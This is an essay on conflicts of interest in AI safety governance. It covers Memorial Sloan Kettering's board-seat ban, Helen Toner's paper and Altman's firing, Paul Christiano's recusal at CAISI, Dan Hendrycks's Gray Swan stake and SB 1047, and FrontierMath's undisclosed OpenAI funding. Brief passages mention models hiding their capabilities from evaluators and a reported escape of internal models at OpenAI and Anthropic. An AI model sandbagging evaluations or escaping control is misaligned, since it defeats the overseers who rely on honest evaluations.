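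Craig Thompson, the chief executive of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, was a director of Merck, which makes the cancer drug Keytruda and paid him about $300,000 in 2017. His seat on the board was publicly known. On 1 October 2018 some of the hospital's doctors called for a vote of no confidence in him, which was never held. The next day he left the boards of Merck and of Charles River Laboratories, a company that helps others to develop drugs.

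Memorial Sloan Kettering announced its ban on senior executives holding industry board seats in a memo to staff on 11 January 2019. BioCentury's *MSKCC says senior execs may not hold industry board seats* (2019) reported that the ban covers outside for-profit health and science companies and companies spun out of the hospital. Members of the hospital's governing board may no longer invest in start-ups that the hospital helped to found. Employees who represent the hospital on a company's board may not take shares or other personal pay for doing so.

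The new rules would have kept Thompson off Merck's board and Baselga off Varian's. But the largest payment to Baselga, more than $3 million from the Swiss drug company Roche, was for his stake in a start-up that Roche bought, not for serving on a board, so the rules would not have made him disclose it. The ban also applied only to top executives, and nine of the hospital's doctors were still directors of public companies when it was announced.

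In 2018 the hospital described its compliance programme as rigorous and comprehensive. In April 2019 Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm hired by the hospital, reported on its review of 25,000 documents and 36 interviews. According to Advisory Board (2019), the firm found that top executives had failed to report financial ties and that the hospital had no protocols for assessing its employees' relationships with companies. Staff and patients could hardly have discovered this themselves, and the hospital commissioned the review only after journalists published their findings.

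### Whether the benefits need a board seat

Hospitals say medicines reach patients only if academics and companies work together. They also say a leader who sees how a company makes decisions will run a research hospital better, and may bring back partnerships and donors. The chairman of Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston went further, saying that Laurie Glimcher, the institute's chief executive and a director of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, could speak up for patients inside the company.

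Critics accept most of this but deny that it requires a seat on the board. David Rothman, a professor at Columbia University, wrote in the *BMJ* that academics can share what they know without joining a board or taking payment. He called excluding leaders from directorships "the only credible policy", according to *Many top academics and professors serve on US healthcare company boards* (Medical Xpress, 2015). McCoy and colleagues would also ask whether a consultant, a scientific adviser or a less senior professor could bring the same benefit at less risk. They know of no evidence that academic directors have influenced drug prices, one of the first things one would expect a patients' advocate to try to change.

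Hospitals also argue that they could not recruit good leaders if they banned outside boards. But hospitals in other cities have presumably recruited competent leaders, and few of those leaders are directors of publicly traded companies. Kowalczyk, Ryley and colleagues (2021) found in *Boston's hospital chiefs moonlight on corporate boards*, a *Boston Globe* investigation, that five of the seven heads of Boston's major teaching hospitals were directors of such companies. Elsewhere only 8 of 120 were, and none of the 13 in New York.

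A more mundane objection to board service is the time it takes, and a ban addresses this better than any other rule. Elizabeth Nabel, then president of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, attended 30 to 40 board and committee meetings at two companies in 2019. McCoy and colleagues estimated that this took about 18 days of work, not counting travel and preparation. Recusal makes the problem worse, because it removes a leader from decisions that the hospital pays her to make.

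The critics are more convincing where a director mainly contributes knowledge, because it is hard to think of anything a dean could tell a drug company as a director but not as an unpaid adviser. Their argument is weaker where the academic needs a vote to do any good, but few defenders of drug company seats have claimed that academics need one.

### Bans, pay caps and case-by-case approval

Memorial Sloan Kettering is the clearest example of a ban. In 2010, Partners HealthCare, which ran Massachusetts General Hospital and the Brigham, instead capped what its leaders could earn from outside boards at $5,000 a day, but its own board dropped the cap three years later, according to BioPharma Dive. The group, now called Mass General Brigham, also dropped a rule against taking shares. Its executives wanted more flexibility, and other hospitals had looser rules. A single hospital may find it hard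 to keep a strict rule when its competitors don't have one.

Most institutions decide case by case and rely on internal disclosure and recusal. At Dana-Farber, the trustees told Glimcher not to oversee or discuss 10 clinical trials and 14 research and licensing agreements with GlaxoSmithKline. This may well have protected the trials, but it also meant that someone other than the head of the cancer institute had to make decisions about two dozen of its projects. Dana-Farber reconsidered its policies after the events in New York, but Glimcher was still on GlaxoSmithKline's board in 2021.

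Nabel was a director of Moderna while researchers at her hospital were helping to lead the national trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. She left the board in the summer of 2020, after a *Globe* reporter asked how she was managing the conflict, and sold $8.5 million of Moderna shares that year before the trial ended. She said that hospitals oversee such conflicts closely and that her critics did not understand how they do it. In 2021 doctors and students petitioned Harvard Medical School and its hospitals to ban executives from holding paid board seats, according to *Becker's Hospital Review*.

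Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules improved research or patient care. Anderson and his colleagues counted board seats, fees and shares, but did not test whether hospitals whose leaders sat on a drug company's board bought more of its drugs or published more favorable studies of them. McCoy and colleagues found the evidence on both benefits and harms limited and largely anecdotal. Since there is no record of a ban preventing harm, the case for one depends on the size of the risk and the weakness of the claimed benefits.

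### What carries over to AI safety

McCoy and colleagues discuss an example very close to Kolter's position, in which a drug company offers the head of a university's department of medicine a board seat at $150,000 a year. They ask whether the company's business is related to the department's work, whether the seat is likely to bring substantial benefits, what risks it creates, and whether the university can manage those risks without undue burden. They conclude that the university should probably refuse permission, because a head of department makes so many decisions that could affect the company that full recusal might leave her unable to do her job. Much of this also applies when the head of a computer science department sits on the board of a company whose models the department's researchers study. That department could also use one of the remedies they discuss, a "safe haven", which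 is a senior colleague without the conflict to whom staff and students can take their concerns.

The comparison fails because the board seats serve different purposes. Drug companies appoint directors to make the business succeed, and a government regulator decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. AI models need no such approval before release in the United States. An AI safety director may have the job of restraining the company, as Kolter does, and owe his legal duty to a nonprofit. An unpaid adviser could share the same knowledge but could not stop a release. The strongest objection to drug company seats, that academics can help just as well from outside, is therefore much weaker for AI safety seats.

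A safety director may not restrain a company at all. Dana-Farber's chairman also described Glimcher as a voice for patients inside the drug company, but offered little evidence that she had changed its decisions. Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay is better evidence, although it is thin.

Even a convincing case for the board seat does not justify leading a department at the same time. In another example, McCoy and colleagues suggest that a researcher with a valuable outside role could give up their university leadership post. An AI safety director who did this could still halt a release and keep his professorship, but he would no longer decide whether to promote people who study his company's models.

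## Helen Toner and Paul Christiano: OpenAI directors with a second duty

Helen Toner and Paul Christiano had a harder choice than Kolter because part of each one's second job was judging AI companies. Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University while on OpenAI's board. Christiano joined the board in September 2026 and still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates the most capable models for the US government.

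### "Decoding Intentions"

Toner became a director of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2021. She was also director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers. In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, her paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels on how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI.

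Their answer was "costly signals", statements or actions that the sender would lose something by going back on. Any company can promise to be careful, so outsiders learn very little from the promise alone. The paper distinguished four kinds of signal by how the cost arises. A public commitment ties the sender's hands. Sunk costs, such as building a test facility, come at the start. Installment costs come later, such as when the sender agrees to ongoing checks. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them, for example if a more interpretable model turns out to be a better product. The paper applied this scheme to military AI, democratic governments' promises on human rights, and the release of large language models.

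The part on language models caused the trouble, because in it an OpenAI director criticised her own company and praised its main competitor. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Toner and her co-authors criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have set off. They praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke by holding back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. They counted the delay as an installment cost, which follows from their theory because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and a company's claim to be cautious is easier to believe when its caution requires a sacrifice.

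### Altman's objection and the firing

Altman, who was also a director, met Toner to complain about the paper a few weeks before the board fired him. In an email, he said the paper put OpenAI at risk, according to Futurism's summary of a *New York Times* report. The US Federal Trade Commission was then investigating the company over a leak of users' personal data. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Altman also found the paper too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic.

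This was a reasonable worry for a chief executive. A regulator could quote a director's criticism against her own company, and readers might assume that she was drawing on inside knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, also disliked the paper. In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called it a strange thing for her to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He could not remember what the criticism was, only that the article praised Anthropic. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and at least at one point he supported her leaving.

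The two sides disagree about what Altman did next. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that he lied to other directors to push her off the board, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. The Decoder repeats a fuller account from the *New Yorker*, which relied on an unnamed source. According to that source, Altman spoke to the directors one at a time, and when they compared notes, they found that he had falsely described some of them as wanting Toner out. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, and he considered the episode a normal boardroom debate.

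Sutskever's testimony fits parts of both accounts. At least one other director had supported removing Toner, so Altman did not invent all of the support, but he could still have misrepresented what the others thought.

The paper was probably more a trigger for the firing than its underlying cause. Toner says that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing firing him when he tried to remove her. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, another executive, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved. The dispute over the paper gave the directors something they could check themselves,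 because each knew what they had told Altman.

Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley removed Altman in November 2023. Many employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner lost her board seat. Sutskever later said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Willison (2023) quoted that week, was more suspicious. Gwern thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority with which to appoint friendly directors. Her removal would have left five of the six directors, and Altman and his ally Greg Brockman would have needed Sutskever's vote to outnumber D'Angelo and McCauley. Sutskever did support removing Toner at one point, but he also came to want Altman dismissed, so the majority may never have existed. Altman may not have known this, and nobody has produced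 evidence of such a plan.

The dispute came up again in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified that Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths", according to The Ringer (2026). Altman denied fostering a culture of lying and said he believed he was honest, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict does not settle who told the truth about Toner's paper.

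### A company's claim on its director's research

Grants and model access may lead researchers to report results that favor the company providing them. Toner's paper criticized OpenAI. Her conflict came from her board seat, which gave the company a claim on her loyalty. Its chief executive relied on that claim to object to research she had done for a university.

Altman was right that a director owes loyalty to her organisation, but Toner's organisation was a nonprofit with a public mission, and a paper that helps governments tell real caution from talk arguably serves that mission. If loyalty required directors to keep their criticism out of their research, a company could silence a researcher by offering her a board seat. Toner published the passage about ChatGPT anyway, but a younger researcher who valued the seat more might have cut it before anyone complained, and nobody would have known.

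OpenAI's lawyers have hinted at the opposite bias, against OpenAI. At Sutskever's deposition, one of them brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who was also associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. This indirect link could count as a non-financial interest, but a former colleague's marriage is a much weaker tie than a seat on OpenAI's board, which one would expect to make Toner kinder to OpenAI.

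Recusal would have solved little. If Toner had left the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic to Imbrie and Daniels, she would have removed the suspicion of bias, but a specialist in AI policy would have said nothing about the company she knew best, which is roughly what Altman wanted.

Toner had a personal interest in the board's vote on Altman because he was trying to remove her. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule might have required her to abstain. But if directors had to abstain whenever a chief executive had tried to remove them, he could stop the directors he feared from voting by moving against them first. Toner's claim that the board had been discussing Altman's dismissal before he tried to remove her therefore matters a good deal, though it rests mainly on her word and on Sutskever's account of talks with the independent directors.

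### Christiano's posts at OpenAI and CAISI

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

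The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's seats on its board and the SSC, and his non-voting place on the company's board, and described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote, he will recuse himself in that role from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

Press reports were unclear about this arrangement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining both boards as a director and that he "served" at CAISI, which sounds as if he had left. Readers of that article would not have learned that there was a conflict to manage. By early October 2026, there was no public sign that either post had changed.

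Christiano (2026) explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but warned that these were rough personal estimates. He thinks that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce it greatly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that joining the board was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

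Christiano's disclaimer is sensible, but he cannot fully control how others use his name. In its announcement, the Foundation calls him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and presents his arrival as a reason to think its oversight has improved. Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC, the board and OpenAI's leaders take the danger. He does not mention CAISI or the recusal in his statement.

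Christiano handled an earlier conflict more simply, by giving up his role at an AI company before he started work for the government. In 2023 Anthropic chose him as one of the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would come to elect a majority of its directors within four years. Christiano resigned from it in April 2024 to take the government job, whereas in 2026 he kept his government work when he took up a role at an AI company. Another of the first trustees, Jason Matheny, had left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he ran.

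There may be good reasons for the difference. A senior adviser probably has less power than the head of AI safety, and CAISI may have preferred to have him part-time rather than not at all. Neither he nor OpenAI has explained the choice.

### How the recusal is supposed to work

Someone first has to notice that a piece of work affects the interest. This is easy when a file has OpenAI's name on it, but harder when CAISI drafts general advice on testing AI agents, since OpenAI sells agents and would have to decide whether to follow the advice. The announcement does not name who decides such cases. If Christiano does, he has to judge his own conflict, which even an honest person can easily miss. An ethics official would be more neutral but would need enough technical knowledge to see how a change to a test could help one company.

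Christiano's recusal covers all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. If he had stepped back only from evaluations of OpenAI's models, he could still have helped evaluate Anthropic's, and a harsh result for Anthropic might have sent customers to OpenAI. The broader recusal removes that problem and is easy to apply, because nobody has to work out which results would help which company.

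The other half of the recusal is much vaguer. A standard that applies to every developer also applies to OpenAI, so a strict reading of "OpenAI-related" would leave Christiano little to do at CAISI. A loose reading would let him advise on standards and safeguards, which could affect OpenAI more than any single evaluation. Designing a new test falls between general research and evaluation. It is hard to say how strict the recusal is without knowing which of these tasks he has kept.

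Someone else then has to take over the tasks he gives up. If he managed CAISI's evaluators, handing the decision to them would achieve little, because they would know what their boss's other organisation wanted. As an adviser he probably has less influence over them, but a colleague may still ask him informally what he thinks of a difficult result. For the recusal to work, such conversations also have to stop, and CAISI's staff need to know which subjects to avoid. OpenAI has not named a replacement, which is unsurprising because the government decides staffing at CAISI.

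All this is nearly impossible to check from outside. CAISI's evaluations can involve national security, so the public will not see who attended a meeting or commented on a draft. But CAISI could publish a short record of the kinds of work Christiano has recused himself from, when he did so, which official rules on doubtful cases, and how often that official has had to rule. This would reveal nothing about any model. Christiano asks the world to judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify, and his own recusal, disclosed in a single sentence in a footnote, does not yet meet that standard.

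### What the government gives up

Few people know as much about evaluating models as Christiano. According to NIST (2024), the agency that houses CAISI, before he joined the government he started one of the main efforts to have outsiders test frontier models, which is now part of the nonprofit METR. NIST expected him to advise on how to evaluate models and make them safer.

If a model fails to design a dangerous virus, a good evaluator has to work out whether it cannot do so, was badly prompted, or is hiding what it can do. Junior staff can run the test, but they may not notice when a reassuring result means nothing. CAISI loses a good evaluator's judgement on every developer's models, not only OpenAI's.

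The timing makes this more harmful. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued in July that information about what models can do is critical for officials. It reported that the government had pressed OpenAI over the security of its GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI would at first release only to a small group of trusted partners. Officials need reliable evaluations to intervene like this, and Chatham House already found the government's policy on powerful models erratic.

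The size of the loss is uncertain because neither OpenAI nor Christiano has said how much evaluation work he was still doing in 2026. The public also benefits from his seat on the SSC, where he can push to delay a dangerous OpenAI model, whereas CAISI's findings do not by themselves stop a release. Serving on the SSC may be the better use of his time if OpenAI's models are among the most dangerous, but it covers only one company, while at CAISI he could help examine models from several.

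A full resignation from CAISI would have lost the government even more of his working hours than the recusal, but it would have been far easier to verify. The choice between the two depends mostly on how much useful work he can still do while recused, which outsiders cannot tell.

### What recusal cannot reach

Christiano will bring what he learned at CAISI to the SSC's discussions. He probably knows how the government tests for certain dangers, which results alarm officials, and perhaps how competitors' models performed. Secrecy rules can stop him from repeating any of this, but they cannot stop him from using it, even unintentionally. If OpenAI's staff ask whether a test for hacking ability is strict enough, his answer will reflect what he has seen the government do, and OpenAI may be better prepared for a government evaluation than its competitors. That could be good for safety but unfair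 to competitors.

He may also know things about Anthropic from his time on its trust. The trustees had a broad right to request company information, although Anthropic could withhold some of it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). That knowledge is more than two years old, older than what he learned at CAISI, and has lost much of its value in a fast-moving field.

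Information could also usefully flow from OpenAI to CAISI, and recusal may do harm by discouraging this. If Christiano learns at OpenAI of a serious weakness in an unreleased model, and CAISI is unaware of the weakness, he is in the same position as the dean who learns on a company's board that a drug is failing. His recusal gives him a second reason to keep quiet, because as an adviser he has promised to stay out of anything related to OpenAI. He could press OpenAI to report the weakness itself, and if it refused, he could vote against the release or resign. A clear rule on when he may inform the government would serve the public better than leaving him to decide in a crisis.

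OpenAI has described his recusal only on the government's side. Yet the SSC may have to discuss whether to give CAISI early access to a model, how to answer a critical evaluation, or whether to resist a request to hold a model back. Christiano would then be helping OpenAI decide how to deal with his CAISI colleagues. As an observer on the company's board, he may also hear its business reasons for resisting them. Both of his employers are supposed to care about safety, so they will often want the same thing, but they can disagree about timing, secrecy and how much evidence is enough.

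OpenAI may have a private rule for this. If it does, it could publish the rule with little effort by stating whether Christiano leaves the room when the SSC discusses CAISI and naming the person who decides when he is unsure.

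## Dan Hendrycks: a safety start-up and a safety bill

In July 2024 Dan Hendrycks, Kolter's co-founder at Gray Swan, announced he would give up his whole stake in the company. Critics had accused him of backing a California bill that would have brought Gray Swan customers. He stayed as an unpaid adviser, and he has also advised two much larger AI companies, xAI for $1 a year and Scale AI for $12 a year.

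### The events of 2024

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco that he founded after earning a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. In 2023 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, approached the Center about regulating AI. The Center then set up a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, partly because charities like the Center can do only limited lobbying. The fund co-sponsored Wiener's bill, SB 1047, with the campaign groups Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

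People disagree about how much of the bill the fund wrote. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, claimed that the fund wrote it "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, then the fund's senior policy counsel, who later joined Encode, said the fund gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Hendrycks campaigned for the bill and testified for it before a committee of the state legislature on 2 July 2024.

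Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July, two weeks after that testimony, with the products Shade and Cygnet. Until then it had worked in secret, so the public had little chance of knowing that a leading advocate of the bill part-owned an AI security company. This is probably the fairest criticism of Hendrycks, and it applies whatever the bill said about audits.

The accusation spread within a day. Hendrycks replied on 17 July that the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm does ("did you actually do the stuff you said you did") and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Two days later Pirate Wires set out the full case against him, arguing that he could profit from a market he had helped legislators create and that his company could end up setting the standards for judging whether a model is safe.

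Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it took no position on the bill and was not, and would not become, a compliance auditor. It said Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and continue as an adviser without pay or equity.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His objections, which were unrelated to Gray Swan, were that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

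### Which audits the bill required

When committees of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, took up the bill in June 2024, it required no audits and only required a new state agency to create an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains that the committee made audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model covered by the bill.

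The committee approved this on 18 June, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The requirement at the centre of the allegation was therefore only four weeks old when Gray Swan launched. The committee presented it as its own amendment, though the sponsors may have asked for it privately.

On 19 August, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave the start date for the bill's audits as 2028, but the final text in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives 1 January 2026. Legislators probably changed the date in one of the two rounds of amendments that FastDemocracy lists for 19 and 22 August. Hendrycks had announced his divestment by then. If he had kept his shares, he would have been part-owner of an AI security company while promoting a bill whose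 audits would now start two years earlier.

The final text required a developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was complying with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any violations, and the developer's internal controls. The state would issue rules by 2027 to protect auditors' independence. These requirements applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. The committee estimated in June that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of that computing power, so auditors would have had very few customers at first, and perhaps none.

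Hendrycks had said the audits would leave out technical judgement, and he was mostly right. Checking a company's records against its promises is a job for an accounting firm, and even Pirate Wires accepted that Gray Swan would not be the independent auditor. But the auditor would have to check that the company had taken "reasonable care" to put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It could hardly do that without assessing whether the safeguards were any good, which is closer to technical judgement.

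### Whether Gray Swan could have gained

Gray Swan stood to gain more from the bill's other requirements for developers than from its audits. The bill required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It also required them to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to add safeguards. Pirate Wires argued that an auditor would need data from a tool like Shade.

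A government contract is better evidence than the product names. Gray Swan had already won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government for "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement", which is very close to what the bill would have required of developers. Developers could have done the work themselves or hired a competitor, however. The committee also noted that developers already claimed to carry out similar assessments voluntarily, so it is hard to guess how much new business the bill would have created.

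Under a less noticed clause, a court could consider whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of developers with comparable models when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. This could have increased demand for testing over time, because once one company bought better testing, its competitors would have had a legal reason to do the same. The clause gives some support to Pirate Wires' worry about who would set the standards, although it would have helped any good testing company, not just Gray Swan.

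Gray Swan's denial was therefore accurate about audits, but its broader claim that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill" is hard to accept. The company sold testing and safeguards, and the bill would have made both compulsory for the richest developers.

So Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He owned part of a company that the bill could help while he was asking legislators to trust his judgement that the state needed the bill. The conflict was less serious because the bill covered few developers.

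The evidence suggests that Hendrycks didn't back the bill because of Gray Swan. He was already warning publicly about extinction in 2023. The compulsory audits came from a committee, and nine days after the company launched, he agreed to give up his stake. If he had planned the bill as a way to get rich, he would probably have kept the stake longer, especially with the final vote only a month away.

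Supporters sometimes cite a figure of $20 million to make the same point. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side of the story from anonymous sources, wrote that Hendrycks had given away about that much equity in an AI company because of the accusations. A footnote corrects this: the $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down, and his Gray Swan stake was worth far less. There appears to be no public valuation of the Gray Swan stake, and the xAI figure rests on his own account.

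### What the divestment settled and what it left

Divestment was the right remedy for Hendrycks's financial interest, because once he had given up his shares, a rise in Gray Swan's value could no longer make him richer. Recusal would not have worked, because he would have had to stop campaigning for the bill. He could have kept the shares and disclosed them, as some advocates of auditing do when their proposals would enlarge their own market, but then legislators would have had to guess how far to discount his advice. Gray Swan could have made the divestment more convincing by saying who received the shares and on what terms.

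Hendrycks still had other interests in Gray Swan's success. The company said it looked forward to his contributions "to our products and services", so he would continue to help improve products whose sales the bill might increase. He had founded the company with colleagues and presumably still cared whether they prospered. His reputation would also benefit if Gray Swan's methods became standard. He could not have sold these interests, though they are probably weaker than a founder's shares.

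When Hendrycks defended himself on 17 July, he called himself an adviser, although Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". As in Kolter's case, the word "adviser" obscures part of his role, because most readers will take it to mean an outsider who gives an occasional opinion.

Pirate Wires also brought up the Center's belief that AI could cause human extinction, and the roughly $10 million it had received from Open Philanthropy. The belief is not a conflict of interest but Hendrycks's view on the question the bill addressed, which he has never hidden. If strong views counted as conflicts, everyone who cared enough to lobby would have one. The donations are closer to a conflict, since a nonprofit that campaigns against a danger may find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small. But the Center would have had that interest even without Gray Swan.

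### The critics' own interests

Some of the bill's opponents had much more money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, was among the investors who pressed Wiener to change the bill, according to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein* (2024). Few start-ups could have afforded to train a model large enough for the bill to cover, but many build on free models from companies such as Meta. Investors argued that those companies would stop releasing models if they could be liable for what other people did with them.

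A conflict of interest on the other side doesn't answer the allegation against Hendrycks. An investor's conflict is also easier to allow for, because people expect investors to defend their investments, whereas Hendrycks spoke as the head of a nonprofit.

The closer comparison is with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who wrote an article in *Fortune* against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li, saying she was viewed as California's top AI academic. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither the article nor the politicians who relied on it mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Newsom named her an adviser on AI governance the day he vetoed the bill.

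Li may well have opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to her company. She deserves the same benefit of the doubt about her motives as Hendrycks, and the same judgment about her conflict of interest. Astral Codex Ten is a partisan source here, but its complaint is a good one. Legislators heard from two scientists with AI companies, and in both cases they relied on the other side to discover the interest and tell them about it. Asking every expert to declare such interests at the start would have treated both scientists alike.

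### A dollar a year at xAI, twelve at Scale AI

Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. The job came out of a conversation he started by emailing a senior employee to ask how the company would approach safety. He told Time that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train their models. He receives no equity there either, and he told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that the job pays "12x my xAI role".

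These terms are stricter than those of most company advisers. At xAI they also mattered for the bill, because xAI was building the kind of model that the bill might have covered. Unlike a shareholder, Hendrycks did not have to weigh how the bill's costs to xAI or its competitors might affect his own finances.

But the main attraction was influence rather than money. Hendrycks told Time that he expected xAI to become a leading developer and wanted to help make its systems as safe as possible. That is a good reason to take the post, but it also gives him something to lose, because Musk could stop listening to him if the Center published a damaging assessment of an xAI model. After joining, Hendrycks repeated an earlier warning that competition between developers was the largest risk. This shows some independence, although warning about the whole industry is much easier than criticizing a product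 of the company he advises.

The influence seems to have gone both ways. Musk endorsed SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Astral Codex Ten supposes that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit. If so, his unpaid post helped win the bill one of its most useful supporters, and he would have had good reason to stay on good terms with Musk while the bill was before the legislature.

The companies benefit as well. Goldman thought Hendrycks would bring Scale AI connections across the industry and perhaps, through Musk, to the incoming Trump administration. A safety expert who takes no real pay may be more valuable to a company than a highly paid one, because people are more likely to believe he is independent.

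Scale AI may also have benefited Hendrycks's Center. Hendrycks said the two had spent the previous year working together on research and on evaluating the safety and capabilities of models. If Scale AI provided staff, data or computing for this work, that support would have been worth far more than his $12 salary, which is therefore a poor measure of the tie. It would be more useful to know what each side put into the joint research, and whether Scale AI could see or delay results about the developers who buy its data.

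SB 1047 would have barred members of the board overseeing its rules from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. It would also have barred them from holding an incompatible occupation, "whether gainful or not", so unpaid ties could apparently count as conflicts. Read strictly, the second rule might have kept an xAI adviser off the board even if the adviser was paid only $1 a year. The first rule might still have allowed a member to own shares in Gray Swan, since a company that only sells testing tools was not clearly subject to the board's regulation.

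Hendrycks still held the xAI post on the same terms in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference profile. No public record from 2026 appears to show whether he still advises xAI, Scale AI or Gray Swan. He remains active at the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote its *AI Safety Newsletter* as late as November 2026. The newsletter's headlines that year included the escape of internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and an accusation of recklessness against Anthropic. Both companies compete with xAI, so readers have good reason to ask whether he still advises it.

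## FrontierMath: a benchmark whose funder was not named

In 2024 more than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, a test of how well AI systems do mathematics. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the test and would own their problems. They found out only after OpenAI had used their work to advertise a new model.

### What FrontierMath measures

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath from several hundred original problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one problem, and several days for the hardest. A model can reason at length and run code before it submits an answer, which a program marks right or wrong.

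Epoch keeps nearly all the problems secret. A model trained on a problem and its answer could repeat the answer without being able to do the mathematics, so a FrontierMath score means little unless readers know who has seen the problems.

FrontierMath measures a model's capability, not whether the model is dangerous. But a developer that promises stricter safeguards once its models reach a certain level of capability needs a sound way to measure it, and outsiders need a measure they can check. The benchmark is also a clear example of academics building a test for a company whose products it will measure, as in much safety testing.

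### From the paper to the apology

The paper that introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 did not mention OpenAI's funding. At the time, the best models solved no more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of 25.2%. On the same day Epoch added a footnote to the paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported.

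In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the mathematicians had still not been told about OpenAI's part in the project. The contractor wrote that most of them had believed only Epoch would use their problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open from the start.

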